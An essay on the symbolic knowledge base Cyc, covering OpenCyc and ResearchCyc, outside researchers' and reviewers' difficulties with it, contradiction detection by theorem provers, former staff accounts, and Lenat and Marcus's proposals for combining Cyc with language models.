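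Lenat and Marcus don't report testing their claim on readers. The same paper also sets a higher standard. Its first requirement for a trustworthy AI is that the AI explain its reasoning as concisely as appropriate, leaving out what the user already knows. Cyc didn't meet that standard in the Halo pilot or at the Cleveland Clinic in 2010. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still thought Cyc's English could be better, and hoped that language models might help.

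Their claim holds up better if "interpretable" means that a person with enough time can check any step and find out who entered the assertions behind it. That is valuable when a lot depends on one answer. A hospital contesting an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation could reasonably have someone spend three hours checking a thousand steps. But one query at the Cleveland Clinic returned a list of 1,132 patients, and a doctor who gets a list that long can open only a few of the justifications and hope the rest are similar.

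## What outside researchers found when they used OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

Cycorp's staff helped the doctors at the Cleveland Clinic and the officers in the DARPA trials. Researchers who downloaded OpenCyc or ResearchCyc, the two versions Cycorp released to outsiders, mostly had to work things out from what was in the package. Some of their difficulties came from Cyc's size. Others arose because the package was incomplete, poorly documented or hard to run, which would have troubled users of a much smaller knowledge base too.

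### What Cycorp released and what it kept

Cycorp announced OpenCyc in July 2001 and released the first version the next year, according to *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc* by Michael Bergman (2017), who had used parts of OpenCyc in his own knowledge bases. Version 0.9, which De Oliveira (2005) announced for Cycorp, was five times larger than the previous version. OSNews reported that version 1.0 had the "complete Cyc ontology".

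| Version | Year | Terms | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2005 | over 47,000 | over 300,000 |
| 1.0 | 2006 | over 260,000 | over 1.8 million |
| 4.0, the last | 2012 | about 239,000 | about 2,093,000 |

Some sources give 2,039,000 facts for version 4.0, probably because somebody swapped two digits. The number of terms seems to drop from version 1.0 to version 4.0, perhaps because Cycorp changed what it counted.

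These numbers make OpenCyc look more like Cyc than it was. Most of its assertions were taxonomic, meaning they placed things in collections and collections in larger collections. Cycorp left out the if-then rules and most other kinds of fact. In the Ana example, OpenCyc would have the assertion that bakers are people but not the rule that people have to be awake to eat, so it could conclude that Ana is a person but not that she is awake.

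OpenCyc came with a browser, descriptions of CycL and an inference engine that users could run but whose source code they couldn't read. One OSNews reader complained that a system with a closed core wasn't quite "open". In IEEE Spectrum's *Playing With Cyc*, a journalist who tried an early version found detailed knowledge about subjects as varied as cats and *Anna Karenina* but patchy coverage overall, and concluded that half a gigabyte "isn't nearly enough to emulate the brain".

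ResearchCyc did include rules, and by October 2005 Cycorp was offering it free to universities and companies for research. But it left out material that Cycorp considered proprietary, so outsiders who tested either release tested only part of Cyc.

Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in March 2017 without notice. It said that releasing a fragment of Cyc had led to diverging versions and made people mistake the fragment for Cyc itself. It also described OpenCyc as an "experiment" that had caused more confusion than it was worth. Bergman doubted that something that had lasted 15 years could be an experiment. People had downloaded it at least 60,000 times, and the summer before, senior staff had told outsiders that a major new release was "imminent". Cycorp didn't answer Bergman's questions, but he suspected that the company had lost interest after OpenCyc's main supporters left and Lucid.ai, a venture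 to sell Cyc, failed to raise the money it expected.

Its stated reason was partly fair. Someone who found that OpenCyc couldn't work out whether Ana was awake might well have blamed Cyc. Cycorp could have reduced the confusion by releasing more of the rules.

### Searching for tea and for Bill Clinton's hobbies

Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran tried to use ResearchCyc to improve web searches, and described the problems they met in *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007). *Improving web-query processing through semantic knowledge and user feedback*, which appears to come from the same project, lists the obstacles more fully.

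The idea was sensible because search engines matched words, and ResearchCyc had information about what those words could mean. For the search "Clinton hobbies", the software looked up "Clinton" and found Bill, Hillary and Chelsea. After the user chose Bill, the software excluded the other two from the search, on the principle that a page about the wrong meaning of a word is irrelevant.

This works well for a word like "bank", where somebody looking for a loan doesn't want to read about rivers. Here it removed every page that mentioned Bill Clinton's wife or daughter, including pages about what he did in his spare time. Nothing in ResearchCyc was false, but the software treated three members of a family as unrelated meanings of one word. Nobody could have foreseen the result by checking the assertions about the Clintons.

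The more basic obstacles had little to do with logic:

- The programming interface had very little documentation. A program that interprets searches has to look up which concepts a word can stand for, and ResearchCyc had a function for this, `getDenotationsOf`, but the documentation didn't mention it. The researchers found it by reading the interface's source code.
- They couldn't get the interface to run under Windows XP or Debian, a version of Linux.
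- ResearchCyc had few synonyms, and it often used terms that weren't the ones people normally use.
- It had no concept for mate, the South American tea, so it couldn't help with the search "drink mate Barcelona".

Better manuals and more testing would have fixed the first two problems, regardless of the number of assertions. The last two came from missing knowledge. ResearchCyc was already so large that the researchers had trouble getting information out of it efficiently, yet it lacked concepts needed to help someone who wanted a cup of tea in Barcelona. Adding more concepts would have filled that gap but made efficient retrieval even harder.

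They addressed these problems by combining ResearchCyc with facts from the web and with other sources, chiefly WordNet, a free database of English words and their synonyms. Conesa had also worked on methods for cutting an ontology down to the part that one application needs. The team considered the early results encouraging despite the obstacles. ResearchCyc's concepts were more densely linked than those in the separate ontologies an earlier project had used, so people had to do less work by hand.

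### A hierarchy that hides its own shape

*Usability of upper level ontologies* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2010) reports that the main obstacle was the number of microtheories, more than 20,000. A newcomer who wants to add an assertion about coats has to find the right microtheory for it.

The team found that the links between microtheories, which should help with this, were misleading. #$ClothingGMt, which holds general information about clothes, inherits from #$ArtifactGMt, which covers manufactured things. That inherits from #$ArtifactGVocabularyMt, which inherits from #$BaseKB at the top. But ResearchCyc also linked every microtheory, including #$ClothingGMt, directly to #$BaseKB. Someone who followed only the direct links could think that clothing was one step from the top, alongside 20,000 other subjects. Conesa and his colleagues called working out the real structure "difficult,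 manual, and error prone".

The extra links don't change what Cyc can conclude, because #$ClothingGMt inherits from #$BaseKB either way. Richard McCullough, an outside user who posted his findings to a mailing list, found the same kind of clutter when he loaded part of Cyc's hierarchy into his own software. It flagged 24 collections that had two or three parents, and 169 microtheories. McCullough proposed deleting the redundant higher links and pointed out that this wouldn't affect any inferences.

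He also considered any overlap between categories an error, but Cyc's builders did not. A thing can reasonably be both a garment and a work of art. His list therefore probably mixed useless links with deliberate ones, which a program that only counts parents can't distinguish.

A program can, however, find direct links that duplicate a longer chain of links and hide them from the reader. Hiding them is safer than deleting them. Suppose #$ClothingGMt links to #$ArtifactGVocabularyMt both directly and through #$ArtifactGMt, and an ontologist later moves #$ClothingGMt out from under #$ArtifactGMt. If the direct link has been deleted, #$ClothingGMt loses the vocabulary for manufactured things, and a query about coats may fail for no visible reason.

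Conesa and his colleagues thus identified a fault in how ResearchCyc displayed its structure, which better software could have fixed. Even with a cleaner display, people would still have had to choose among 20,000 microtheories. Trained ontologists could need several minutes to make each choice. At five minutes per assertion, one person would need about four years of full-time work to place 100,000 assertions.

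### The group that kept using it

One outside group has used Cyc's content successfully for decades. Kenneth Forbus's Qualitative Reasoning Group at Northwestern University studies how people reason by analogy and with rough descriptions of quantities, such as "the water is getting hotter". According to its *NextKB*, the group has used material from OpenCyc and ResearchCyc in almost all of its projects.

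The group kept Cyc's concepts but replaced its inference engine with their own, FIRE, which relies more on analogy than on searching backward from a question, the method used to infer that Ana was awake. The researchers extracted the knowledge they wanted from Cyc partly by program and partly by hand. They then combined OpenCyc's ontology with their own dictionary, WordNet, and two other databases, FrameNet and VerbNet, which describe how English words are used in sentences. They also added ways to represent sketches, space and physical processes. Like Conesa's team, they found that Cyc needed more information about words.

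They released the result, NextKB, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. People can download it as plain text, with one file per microtheory, so they can see what is in a particular context by opening its file. There is also a browser, a guide to the ontology, a table of how many facts each file contains and a manual for FIRE.

Members of the group still consider microtheories "invaluable", according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), which describes the group's system for building artificial assistants. Microtheories let the system use either of two incompatible models of physics, and they speed up reasoning by leaving less to search. Like Lenat, the group is concerned about keeping the top of the hierarchy clear of facts that don't belong everywhere.

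According to the same paper, extending the ontology "just requires" finding the right place in the hierarchy. For Conesa's team, that was the hard part. Scale probably explains much of the difference, since NextKB has roughly 690 microtheories, about one for every 29 in ResearchCyc. The people who add to NextKB have also worked with it for years and chose what to include. But the Northwestern group could change its engine's code and had written its own documentation, so its success doesn't show how much of the Conesa team's trouble came from size alone. The group also didn't test how well newcomers could predict what NextKB would conclude.

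The group credits Cycorp's "heroic and persistent efforts" with producing a clean ontology, and adds that any errors in NextKB may be the group's own.

Bergman was less satisfied with the same ontology. He objected to how much weight it gave to whether things are tangible or partly tangible, and to how it separated events, actions and situations. When he and his colleagues built KBpedia, they kept many of OpenCyc's lower hierarchies but replaced the entire upper structure. SAIC's team in the DARPA program had done the reverse, using only Cyc's upper layer.

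Bergman understood the upper layer well enough to reject it, and the lower hierarchies were still useful without it. This gives some support to Lenat's view that the top of an ontology doesn't have to be perfect. Some designs were harder to transfer. The Northwestern group has tried to convert NextKB to OWL, a standard language for sharing ontologies on the web, but has finished only four microtheories. Those files leave out predicates with more than two arguments, so they can't directly represent the fact that the bakery is between the bank and the school.

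### Matching Cyc with Wikipedia

Other researchers tried to fill gaps in Cyc with information from Wikipedia. They first had to find which article, if any, described each Cyc concept. In 2008 Olena Medelyan and Catherine Legg wrote a program that did this by comparing Wikipedia's links with Cyc's categories. They tested it on 9,333 matches that one person had made by hand. It scored 90% on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed matches, and it found articles for about 63% of Cyc's common-sense categories.

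They also asked six people to match 100 Cyc concepts to articles. The program agreed with these people about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a good result for the program, but people who read the same Cyc concept did not always choose the same article.

A year later Samuel Sarjant, Legg and two colleagues used such matches to add about 35,000 new concepts to ResearchCyc automatically. Twenty-two people checked samples and judged most of them correctly categorized. The team also entered the new assertions one at a time so that Cyc could reject any that contradicted what it already had. Like Cycorp's own checks, this would miss a false assertion that contradicted nothing in Cyc.

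### Theorem provers look for contradictions

Outsiders could also test Cyc's assertions with a different reasoner. Automatic theorem provers can search for contradictions, but most require first-order logic, and CycL goes beyond it. A translator can, for instance, replace Cyc's single rule for predicates like "biological mother" with a separate statement for each predicate, such as "nothing is its own biological mother" or "nothing is its own employer." In 2005 Deepak Ramachandran, with Pace Reagan and Keith Goolsbey of Cycorp, translated about 90% of ResearchCyc into first-order logic and tried several provers on it.

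Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, later tested a translated fragment of OpenCyc. A prover can't usually show that a very large set of statements is consistent, so they looked for small groups that weren't:

1. Choose a symbol, such as the name of a predicate.
2. Collect statements that contain it.
3. Add statements that help define the symbols in those statements, and repeat this until nothing new turns up or the group reaches a size limit.
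4. Give the group to a prover for a few seconds and see whether it can derive a contradiction.

If a group of statements contains a contradiction, so does the whole knowledge base. The prover also shows which statements it used to derive the contradiction, so people need to read only those.

The team first tried this on SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which Cyc partly inspired. The version they used had 55,588 statements. Its builders had believed it was consistent until a competition between theorem provers showed otherwise, and they had corrected it several times since. The new method found 653 groups with contradictions. All of them relied on the same faulty statement, a definition of the union of two sets in which somebody had written "instance" instead of "member". When the researchers removed it, they found no more contradictions.

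That doesn't prove there were none, because the prover had three seconds for each group and ran out of time on about 85% of the 48,600 it received. It did best on small groups and worst on large ones. The number of combinations is a problem even for a program that can read a whole knowledge base.

OpenCyc contained two contradictions. The prover needed seven statements for the first, including these two, rewritten here in CycL:

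```
(implies
  (isa ?X TemporalStuffType)
  (geographicalSubRegionTypes ?X ?X))
(implies
  (geographicalSubRegionTypes ?A ?B)
  (isa ?A TemporalStuffType))
```

A temporal stuff type is, roughly, a kind of thing whose shorter stretches are also that kind of thing. The first half of a walk is still a walk, so walking is a temporal stuff type. By the first statement, walks are therefore a type of geographical subregion of walks. Schulz and colleagues called this "clearly a mistake" in Cyc itself.

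The statements seem to result from two reasonable decisions, though the study doesn't trace their history. One ontologist may have declared that every type of region is a subregion type of itself, just as every set is a subset of itself. Another may have specified that the relation applies to temporal stuff types. That category includes regions, since France in the morning is still France, but it also includes walks. If this is what happened, neither decision would have looked wrong to someone who checked it without the other.

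Cyc has microtheories and default-true assertions, which can keep some conflicts from doing harm. Ordinary first-order logic has neither, so a contradiction in a first-order translation could be harmless in Cyc itself. The statement about walks is probably still a mistake, because it is false as a general rule and not just in a few exceptional cases.

Once the prover had picked out seven statements, people who hadn't written them could see what was wrong. Readable names helped, because nobody could have recognised that one predicate was about time and the other about geography if they had been called G1 and G2.

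The second contradiction involved 20 statements. Two of them mixed up temporal objects with physical parts, but Schulz and his colleagues couldn't tell whether those two were the cause. They had advantages that a reader of the full OpenCyc would have lacked: they were specialists in logic, they had a complete list of the statements involved, and they knew that something on it was wrong.

SUMO's builders could correct their mistake and run the tests again. Pease and Schulz's *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* describes tools and working habits for doing this regularly with tens of thousands of statements. Outsiders can't do the same with Cyc, which has hundreds of times as many. Cycorp published no new version of OpenCyc after 2012, so there is no later release to check for fixes to either contradiction.

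## What reviewers, visitors and former staff could establish about Cyc

Schulz and his colleagues could find a faulty assertion about walks because they had a copy of OpenCyc. Most people who have judged Cyc had less of it to examine. Before 2002 there was no public version, and the private one was hard to get. In an online exchange (Goetz and Sandvik, 1994), Phil Goetz explained that Cyc was free, but that users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and MCC wouldn't give it to anyone whose security wasn't good enough. About seven months earlier, Goetz had asked MCC about using Cyc for interactive fiction, and MCC had promised to send the forms but never did.

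Reviewers therefore had to judge Cyc largely by what its builders wrote about it. In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed reviews of Lenat and Guha's book on the project, by Charles Elkan and Russell Greiner among others, and a 26-page reply from Guha and Lenat. Davis later described the book as not very readable and more concerned with architecture than with content. Readers could use it to judge whether Cyc's language could express a given kind of sentence, but not whether anybody had entered the sentence or whether Cyc would find it when it was needed.

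Three years later, *The implementation of Cyc*, an outside review, traced twelve years of the project through its publications. The reviewer would also have liked to try the system.

### A short session in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, did get to question Cyc. He visited in 1994, around the time that Cyc's backers judged it mature enough to support a company, and wrote a report on what he saw. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post, summarised the report. Cyc was good at combining facts it already had, and could find inconsistencies and connect different databases. Its general knowledge was patchy:

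| What Cyc had | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of all the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt gave a slightly different account in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), complaining that Cyc had information about the size of a portion of soup but "doesn't know that you die without food". This seems to contradict the second row of the table, which lists a Cyc assertion about people dying of starvation.

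Both accounts could be right. Cyc could infer hunger from a lack of food, and death from starvation, but it had nothing linking hunger to starvation. Someone who read the two assertions would probably say that Cyc contained the fact that people die without food, because English speakers fill in the missing link without noticing. Pratt could find the gap because he asked Cyc questions instead of reading its assertions.

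Finney concluded that nearly everything depended on whether somebody had typed in the particular fact. That may be true of the fact about the sky, but a visitor can't easily tell a missing fact from one that Cyc has but fails to use. Lenat wrote about good assertions that were useless because they were in the wrong microtheory. If the assertion about food and drink was in a context that the query couldn't reach, Pratt would have seen the same blank result as if it were missing.

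Pratt had also brought a long list of prepared questions. Stoffer (2000), in *CYC: Building HAL*, a student paper from the University of New Mexico, quotes a few. In these, Tom is three inches taller than Dick, and Dick is two inches taller than Harry. Cyc would have had to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry, and say whether Tom could be taller than himself or shorter than Dick.

According to Stoffer, Pratt never got the chance to ask the questions on his list. Finney says the session didn't really get as far as the list because the questions were so obviously beyond Cyc. Either way, the visit didn't test whether Cyc could answer them. CycL, the language Cyc uses, has a ready-made way to express that nobody is taller than himself, but Pratt had come to find out about the knowledge base.

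Stoffer reports that Pratt admitted in the end that his expectations had been too high. Finney read the report less gently, as a polite suggestion that Lenat stop making claims he couldn't back up. Finney also found no evidence that the company had invited Pratt or anyone else back a couple of years later to see how much Cyc had improved, and thought this was a bad sign.

Cycorp claimed a more recent success in the 1998 Pentagon test, where it said Cyc had scored better than all the other systems combined. The published results of the crisis questions were less one-sided. In several batches, the rival team was about as accurate as Cyc's on the questions it answered. Finney saw no conflict between Cycorp's claim and Pratt's report. The teams in the Pentagon test had received material about a particular subject, encoded it and then answered questions about it. Cyc and its trainers had years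 of practice at this, but the exercise didn't test whether a system had picked up the things people don't bother to write down.

Pratt thought the underlying idea was wrong, and that researchers should improve machines' ability to reason instead of filling them with facts. Lenat attributed this view to "physics envy", a wish for a few equations of thought that would fit on a T-shirt. A few failed queries couldn't settle that argument. The knowledge base then had about half a million rules, and its builders had recently cut it to a quarter of its former size by removing redundancies, so Pratt saw a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of it.

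### What an evaluation would have to measure

Two decades later, outsiders could download parts of Cyc, but Davis still couldn't find out how good it was as a whole. Most AI researchers considered it an elaborate failure. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", and Davis found that even specialists in knowledge representation more or less agreed. Customers had still kept paying for it, which Davis took to mean that they were reasonably satisfied. But he didn't know what they used Cyc for, so he couldn't tell what their satisfaction showed about it.

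Davis distinguished two things an evaluation could measure. *Precision* is the share of a system's statements that are true, and *coverage* is how much of common sense the system has. He presumed that Cyc's precision was close to 100% but did not take a sample to check.

An outsider could have checked OpenCyc without Cycorp's help. If 300 assertions picked at random all turn out to be true, the share of false ones is probably below 1%, because a share of 1% or more would produce that result less than one time in twenty. The check would take a few days at most, though the reader would have to find out what the constants meant instead of trusting their names. But an error rate of 1% in a knowledge base of 30 million assertions would still mean 300,000 false ones. The check would also miss the if-then rules, which OpenCyc left out and which are probably harder to get right than facts about categories.

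Coverage is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all common sense from which to draw a sample. Davis proposed using several imperfect collections instead. These included existing sets of inference problems, the inferences people need to make in order to follow short stories, and problems from subjects that either Cycorp or the evaluators would choose. For each problem, the evaluators would work through a series of questions:

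1. Does Cyc have the knowledge it needs?
2. If so, does it reach the answer? If it doesn't, are its methods too weak, does it take too long, or does it prefer a wrong answer?
3. If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without making Cyc worse at other questions? How much harder would this be for an outside engineer than for someone experienced with Cyc?

This procedure would have clarified Pratt's list. It would also have tested whether people can predict the effects of an edit, since an engineer who adds an assertion about hunger has to avoid making an answer about something else wrong.

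Davis also wanted Cycorp to publish far more examples of what Cyc could infer. He called the existing number "astonishingly small", and most examples only combined the category hierarchy with restrictions on what a predicate can apply to. He wanted each new example to come with variants, so that readers could see why Cyc didn't follow a wrong line of reasoning.

Testing a few variants of a case can reveal more about a rule in Cyc than the rule's wording does. If Cyc infers that Ana is awake because she is eating, a reader learns only that some rule connects the two. If Cyc still infers that she is awake when a nurse is feeding her through a tube, either the rule is too broad or somebody has classified tube feeding as eating. If Cyc doesn't draw that conclusion, its builders thought about the exception, or at least something else in the knowledge base covers it.

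The whole plan needed four or five experts for several months each, spread over a couple of years, perhaps the same number of part-time consultants, and someone at Cycorp to help them. Recent computer science graduates would test how easy Cyc was to learn. Another team would study one or two subjects closely and report on the gaps and interesting features, without giving a score. Together with the publications that Davis wanted from Cycorp, this comes to a few person-years of work, compared with the roughly 2,000 that had gone into Cyc.

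Even so, the plan did not include asking people to look at some assertions and predict what Cyc would conclude. Davis wanted to find out what Cyc could do and how hard it was to use. An evaluation could settle both questions without showing whether anyone can predict Cyc's conclusions.

### Questions that Cyc generated

CycIC is a set of common-sense questions generated from Cyc to test other AI systems. It gave outsiders some fresh evidence. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, sorted the questions by the templates that had produced them, because he was mainly interested in what they revealed about Cyc itself. These are some of the templates:

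| Template | Number of questions | Example | Davis's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | 673 | Duke bets Ginger that no sea is a picnic ham. Which of them wins? | The bet is nearly always a safe one, so its content hardly matters |
| Missed calls | 639 | April misses a call at 10 a.m. and returns it 11 hours later. When? | Only 288 different questions are possible |
| Strange Town | 327 | People may attend entertainment events only in the graveyard. Daisy is at the cinema. Where is she? | The cinema must be in the graveyard |
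| Falling objects | 247 | Misty drops a blanket off the roof. Is it likely to be damaged? | The second object in each question is a pointless distraction |
| Durations | 136 | Which of these typically lasts a few seconds? | Some of the things listed have no obvious typical length |
| Car inspections | 13 | A Suzuki has passed its inspection. Which part has no issues? | The questions aren't even right |

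The questions mention things as varied as moon snails, purple mangosteens and the Puerto Rican crested toad, and Cyc has to classify each one correctly for the question to work. The reasoning is usually short. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques".

That description fits the questions, but it may be unfair to Cyc, because the questions show some of what Cyc can do but not the most difficult thing it can do. The templates had to produce a large number of questions automatically, and arithmetic about telephone calls is an easy way to do that.

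The CycIC questions come close to testing whether people can predict Cyc's answers, perhaps by accident, because anyone who answers one is in effect guessing what Cyc will answer. Most of the answers are easy to guess. For example, people can work out without reading any of Cyc's assertions that a dropped blanket won't be damaged.

A few questions are harder. In one Strange Town question, people may play team sports only in the theatre district, and Joy is playing baseball. The options for where she is are the shipyard, the graveyard, the financial district, the botanical garden and the physical universe. Since the theatre district isn't an option, the correct answer is the physical universe, the only option that has to be true, though hardly anybody would say it.

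Another question is what typically lasts 60 seconds, and the options include groanings, July fifths, changes of device state and the first-stage flight of a Minuteman III missile. The missile flight is probably the right answer. Davis was surprised to learn that changes of device state had a typical length at all, and couldn't guess what it would be. The category's name doesn't help much, because it seems to cover both flicking a switch and shutting down a power station.

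The car questions had a more ordinary flaw. Davis pointed out that a car can fail its inspection because of a broken window, a cracked headlight, a broken muffler or a missing bumper. Several of the questions offer more than one of these faults, or something close to them, as options, so a person who knows about cars can't tell which one Cyc will count as correct without also knowing what Cyc had left out.

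### What the staff could see

Cycorp's employees could look up the assertions, read the programs and watch projects from the inside. The most detailed account comes from catpolice, the former employee who posted about the company in 2019. Nobody has verified the account, and catpolice may have had reasons to judge a former employer harshly, but it includes details no visitor could have learned.

The company had won catpolice over by promising that Cyc reasoned deeply from common-sense principles. Many logic-based systems end up as ordinary step-by-step programs in an awkward notation, but Lenat claimed that Cyc had not. After joining, catpolice found that common sense played some part in the reasoning, but that much of what Cyc produced for projects came from algorithms that staff had built by hand in the inference engine or the ontology.

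Often the reason was a deadline. Lenat would expect Cyc to derive a certain answer from general knowledge. When it didn't, and there was a demonstration the next day, a programmer would stay up late writing something to produce that answer. Nobody told Lenat, because the next demonstration was coming soon and wasn't working yet either. According to catpolice, Lenat therefore believed that Cyc had worked out general solutions to problems that people had solved for it one at a time.

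Suppose Cyc has to show the bakery's owner that it can tell who can't work on Tuesday. It has assertions about illness, rest and work, but it keeps failing to connect them. Late on Monday, somebody adds a rule that anyone on the sick list is unavailable for shifts. The next morning Cyc gives the right answer, and everyone watching assumes it used its assertions about illness. The added rule is true, and anyone can read it. But when the owner asks whether Ana could drive the delivery van instead, Cyc has no answer, because the rule covers only shifts.

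Neither Lenat nor the owner could have detected the shortcut from the demonstration. A justification might reveal it, because its supports would include the rule about the sick list. But if the programmer had put the shortcut into the inference engine, the justification might contain only a module's result. Asking about the van would expose the shortcut in both cases, which is a good argument for the variants Davis wanted.

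catpolice called Cyc's code the biggest mess they had ever seen "by an order of magnitude". Some days they did nothing but scroll through different versions of entire systems. The versions did largely the same job, though some were up to 20 years older than others, and nothing indicated which still worked or which one to use. Every programmer at Cycorp dreamed of rewriting the inference engine from scratch, but they didn't agree on how, and by then it was enormous.

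catpolice was not simply hostile. They thought Cycorp had made real technical advances in inference, and regretted that it hadn't shared them. They also described a kind of work for which Cyc was well suited. Suppose Alice worked on a team at one company while Bob worked on a team at another, and the two teams had a joint project at the time. Alice and Bob have probably met. Cyc could trace such connections through records of large numbers of people in seconds, when the same research would take people weeks. For other projects, catpolice suspected that a simpler system would have done nearly as well for much less effort, but admitted to having had little direct contact with customers.

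A Cycorp employee in the same discussion said the company tested Cyc's common sense with a couple of thousand questions that took some reasoning to answer. One was whether a person would dislike touching an incandescent bulb that was on. Cyc answered yes and gave more than 20 lines of support, including that a bulb is too hot to touch when it is on, that touching something too hot causes pain, and that people dislike doing things that cause them discomfort. Two of the lines were identical, and another was the claim that some part was a part of itself.

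Another participant asked about changing the bulb. A sensible person switches the lamp off first, but the bulb stays hot for a while, and Cyc's rule applied only while the lamp was on. The employee agreed that such cases were very complicated. Cyc's builders had to stop adding detail somewhere, or they would end up reasoning about atoms, so they tried to stop at the level of detail a person would consider. That policy is reasonable, but people do know that a bulb stays hot after the lamp is switched off. The participant had never used the rule but found its limit in a few seconds, because the explanation was in plain English and the subject was familiar.

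Former staff disagree about how well Lenat understood the system. After his death in 2023, someone who had spent two summers at Cycorp, first as an ontologist and then as a programmer, recalled that he obviously understood every detail of the technology. This is difficult to reconcile with catpolice's account, though the summer employee was very junior and the two may have worked there at different times. Both concluded that the approach wasn't working. In the summer employee's experience, one slightly wrong fact could break a chain of reasoning and leave Cyc with nothing to offer, whereas people with slightly wrong information usually just do slightly worse.

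A programmer who worked on Cyc in the late 1980s recalled being bothered by how arbitrary parts of the knowledge base were. The programmer left with a rather low opinion of the project's foundations, but later decided that they had objected because they were looking at Cyc too much as a pure mathematician would.

### A verdict from the archives

Liu's essay, the source of many of the figures for Cyc's cost and size, is also the fullest case against the project. Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Cycorp's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. Liu found that publications about Cyc mostly described ways of putting knowledge into it and rarely what anyone got out of it. Liu also found that Cyc never ran on public benchmarks, and that every commercial use on record relied on standard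 techniques that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sold.

Liu could compare Lenat's predictions with what happened, using forty years of interviews, papers and press reports. These sources are strong evidence about the predictions but weaker evidence about Cycorp's work for customers, because catpolice claimed that the company's most successful projects were closely guarded secrets. That claim can't count for much in Cyc's favour as long as no outsider can examine the projects.

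Some readers who replied to *Obituary for Cyc* in April 2025 thought it overstated Cyc's failure. One pointed out that neural networks had also needed more than forty years to become useful, and another replied that a neural network was already reading cheques in cash machines in the late 1990s. A third thought general intelligence was a high standard for any system. General intelligence is also a different standard from being understandable. A pocket calculator is easy to understand without it, and users could understand a system perfectly well even if it met none of Lenat's ambitions.

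Another reply shows how stories about Cyc change in retelling. The reader remembered a television documentary from childhood in which Cyc concluded that a man was not human while shaving, because electric razors aren't human. When somebody questioned this, the reader looked it up and found a milder version. Cyc had an assertion that people don't have electrical parts. It treated the razor in Fred's hand as part of an entity called "FredWhileShaving", detected the conflict, and asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

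In the documented version, Cyc finds a contradiction and refers it to a person, as its builders intended, rather than drawing the absurd conclusion that people remember. Its question did rest on a mistake, since holding a razor doesn't make it part of you, but anyone who knew only the remembered version would look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Secrecy or size?

Outsiders know little about Cyc largely because Cycorp told them little. They can't say how many of its rules are wrong, what its customers use it for or how much common sense it covers. catpolice thought Cycorp's priorities explained this more than any wish to hide things. Customers often demanded confidentiality, Lenat saw little point in spending money on people who weren't potential investors, and attempts to revive OpenCyc gave way to paid work. Davis's evaluation would have answered some of these questions whether Cyc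 had a million assertions or thirty million.

People who had full access to Cyc also had difficulties, which secrecy can't explain. Some of these difficulties arose because the programs were old. A company that keeps several versions of the same software for 20 years without recording which one works will confuse its employees, even if its knowledge base is small.

The best evidence that size itself causes trouble comes from insiders who weren't criticising Cyc. Lenat's team was surprised to find that each query at the Cleveland Clinic drew on hundreds of older assertions. Sharma and his colleagues got more than a thousand additional answers out of Cyc just by changing the order of its search. Both groups could read anything in Cyc, but they couldn't have said from the assertions alone which ones it would use or which answers it would find in time.

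That is indirect evidence, because none of them asked anybody to predict Cyc's answers, and neither did Pratt, Davis or Liu. Cycorp could have run such a test in a week with the questions it already had. A group of ontologists would have read a hundred queries and the relevant microtheories, then written down what Cyc would answer. A second group would have answered the same queries with what they believed to be true, without seeing any assertions. If the ontologists matched Cyc's answers no more often than the second group, being able to read CycL would not have helped them predict Cyc. The most informative queries would have been the ones Cyc got wrong, because common sense gives the wrong prediction there and only someone who understood the assertions could do better.

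## Proposals to combine Cyc-style logic with language models

A month before he died, Lenat finished a paper with Gary Marcus about combining systems like Cyc with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text and can talk about nearly anything, but it has no list of assertions that a person could check to see where an answer came from. Cyc had such a list, but its coverage had gaps and its English was stilted. Lenat and Marcus hoped that each system could make up for the other's weaknesses.

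They set out 16 requirements for a trustworthy AI, some of which concern understanding. A user who keeps asking "why?" should eventually reach first principles or given facts, with a source for each, which is more than people usually demand of one another. The AI should keep track of contexts, because standing up to cheer is fine at a football game but not in a lecture. It should also record where its facts came from and have a realistic picture of its abilities, so that it doesn't present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer.

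Their complaints about the models of 2023 are out of date. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. It also answered wrongly when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. The best models of late 2026 answer such questions easily and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The requirement about sources is harder to meet, because a better answer doesn't come with a better record of how the model reached it.

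### Five ways to join the two

Lenat and Marcus suggested five ways for the systems to work together:

1. *Cyc checks the model.* People should be suspicious if a model makes a statement that no logical argument supports. They should also be suspicious if Cyc concludes something that hardly anyone has ever written. That second check might have caught the bronze statue that survived melting.
2. *Cyc produces training data.* Nobody writes down that people believe cats can breathe, so Cyc would generate millions or billions of such statements for models to learn from. It could also remove false statements from other training text, or add the context that makes them true.
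3. *The model writes CycL.* It would translate English sentences into rough CycL, and Cyc would repair them. Cyc would then test whether it could already prove or disprove each one, and whether an existing assertion could be strengthened to cover it.
4. *Cyc extends a conversation.* It would draw conclusions from what the user and the model had said, and the model would put them into English.
5. *Cyc supplies the explanation.* The model or a set of statistics would suggest an answer, and Cyc would look for an argument that supports it. In the Cleveland Clinic's work on mutations, this was far faster than having Cyc look for plausible chains of causes without a particular correlation to explain.

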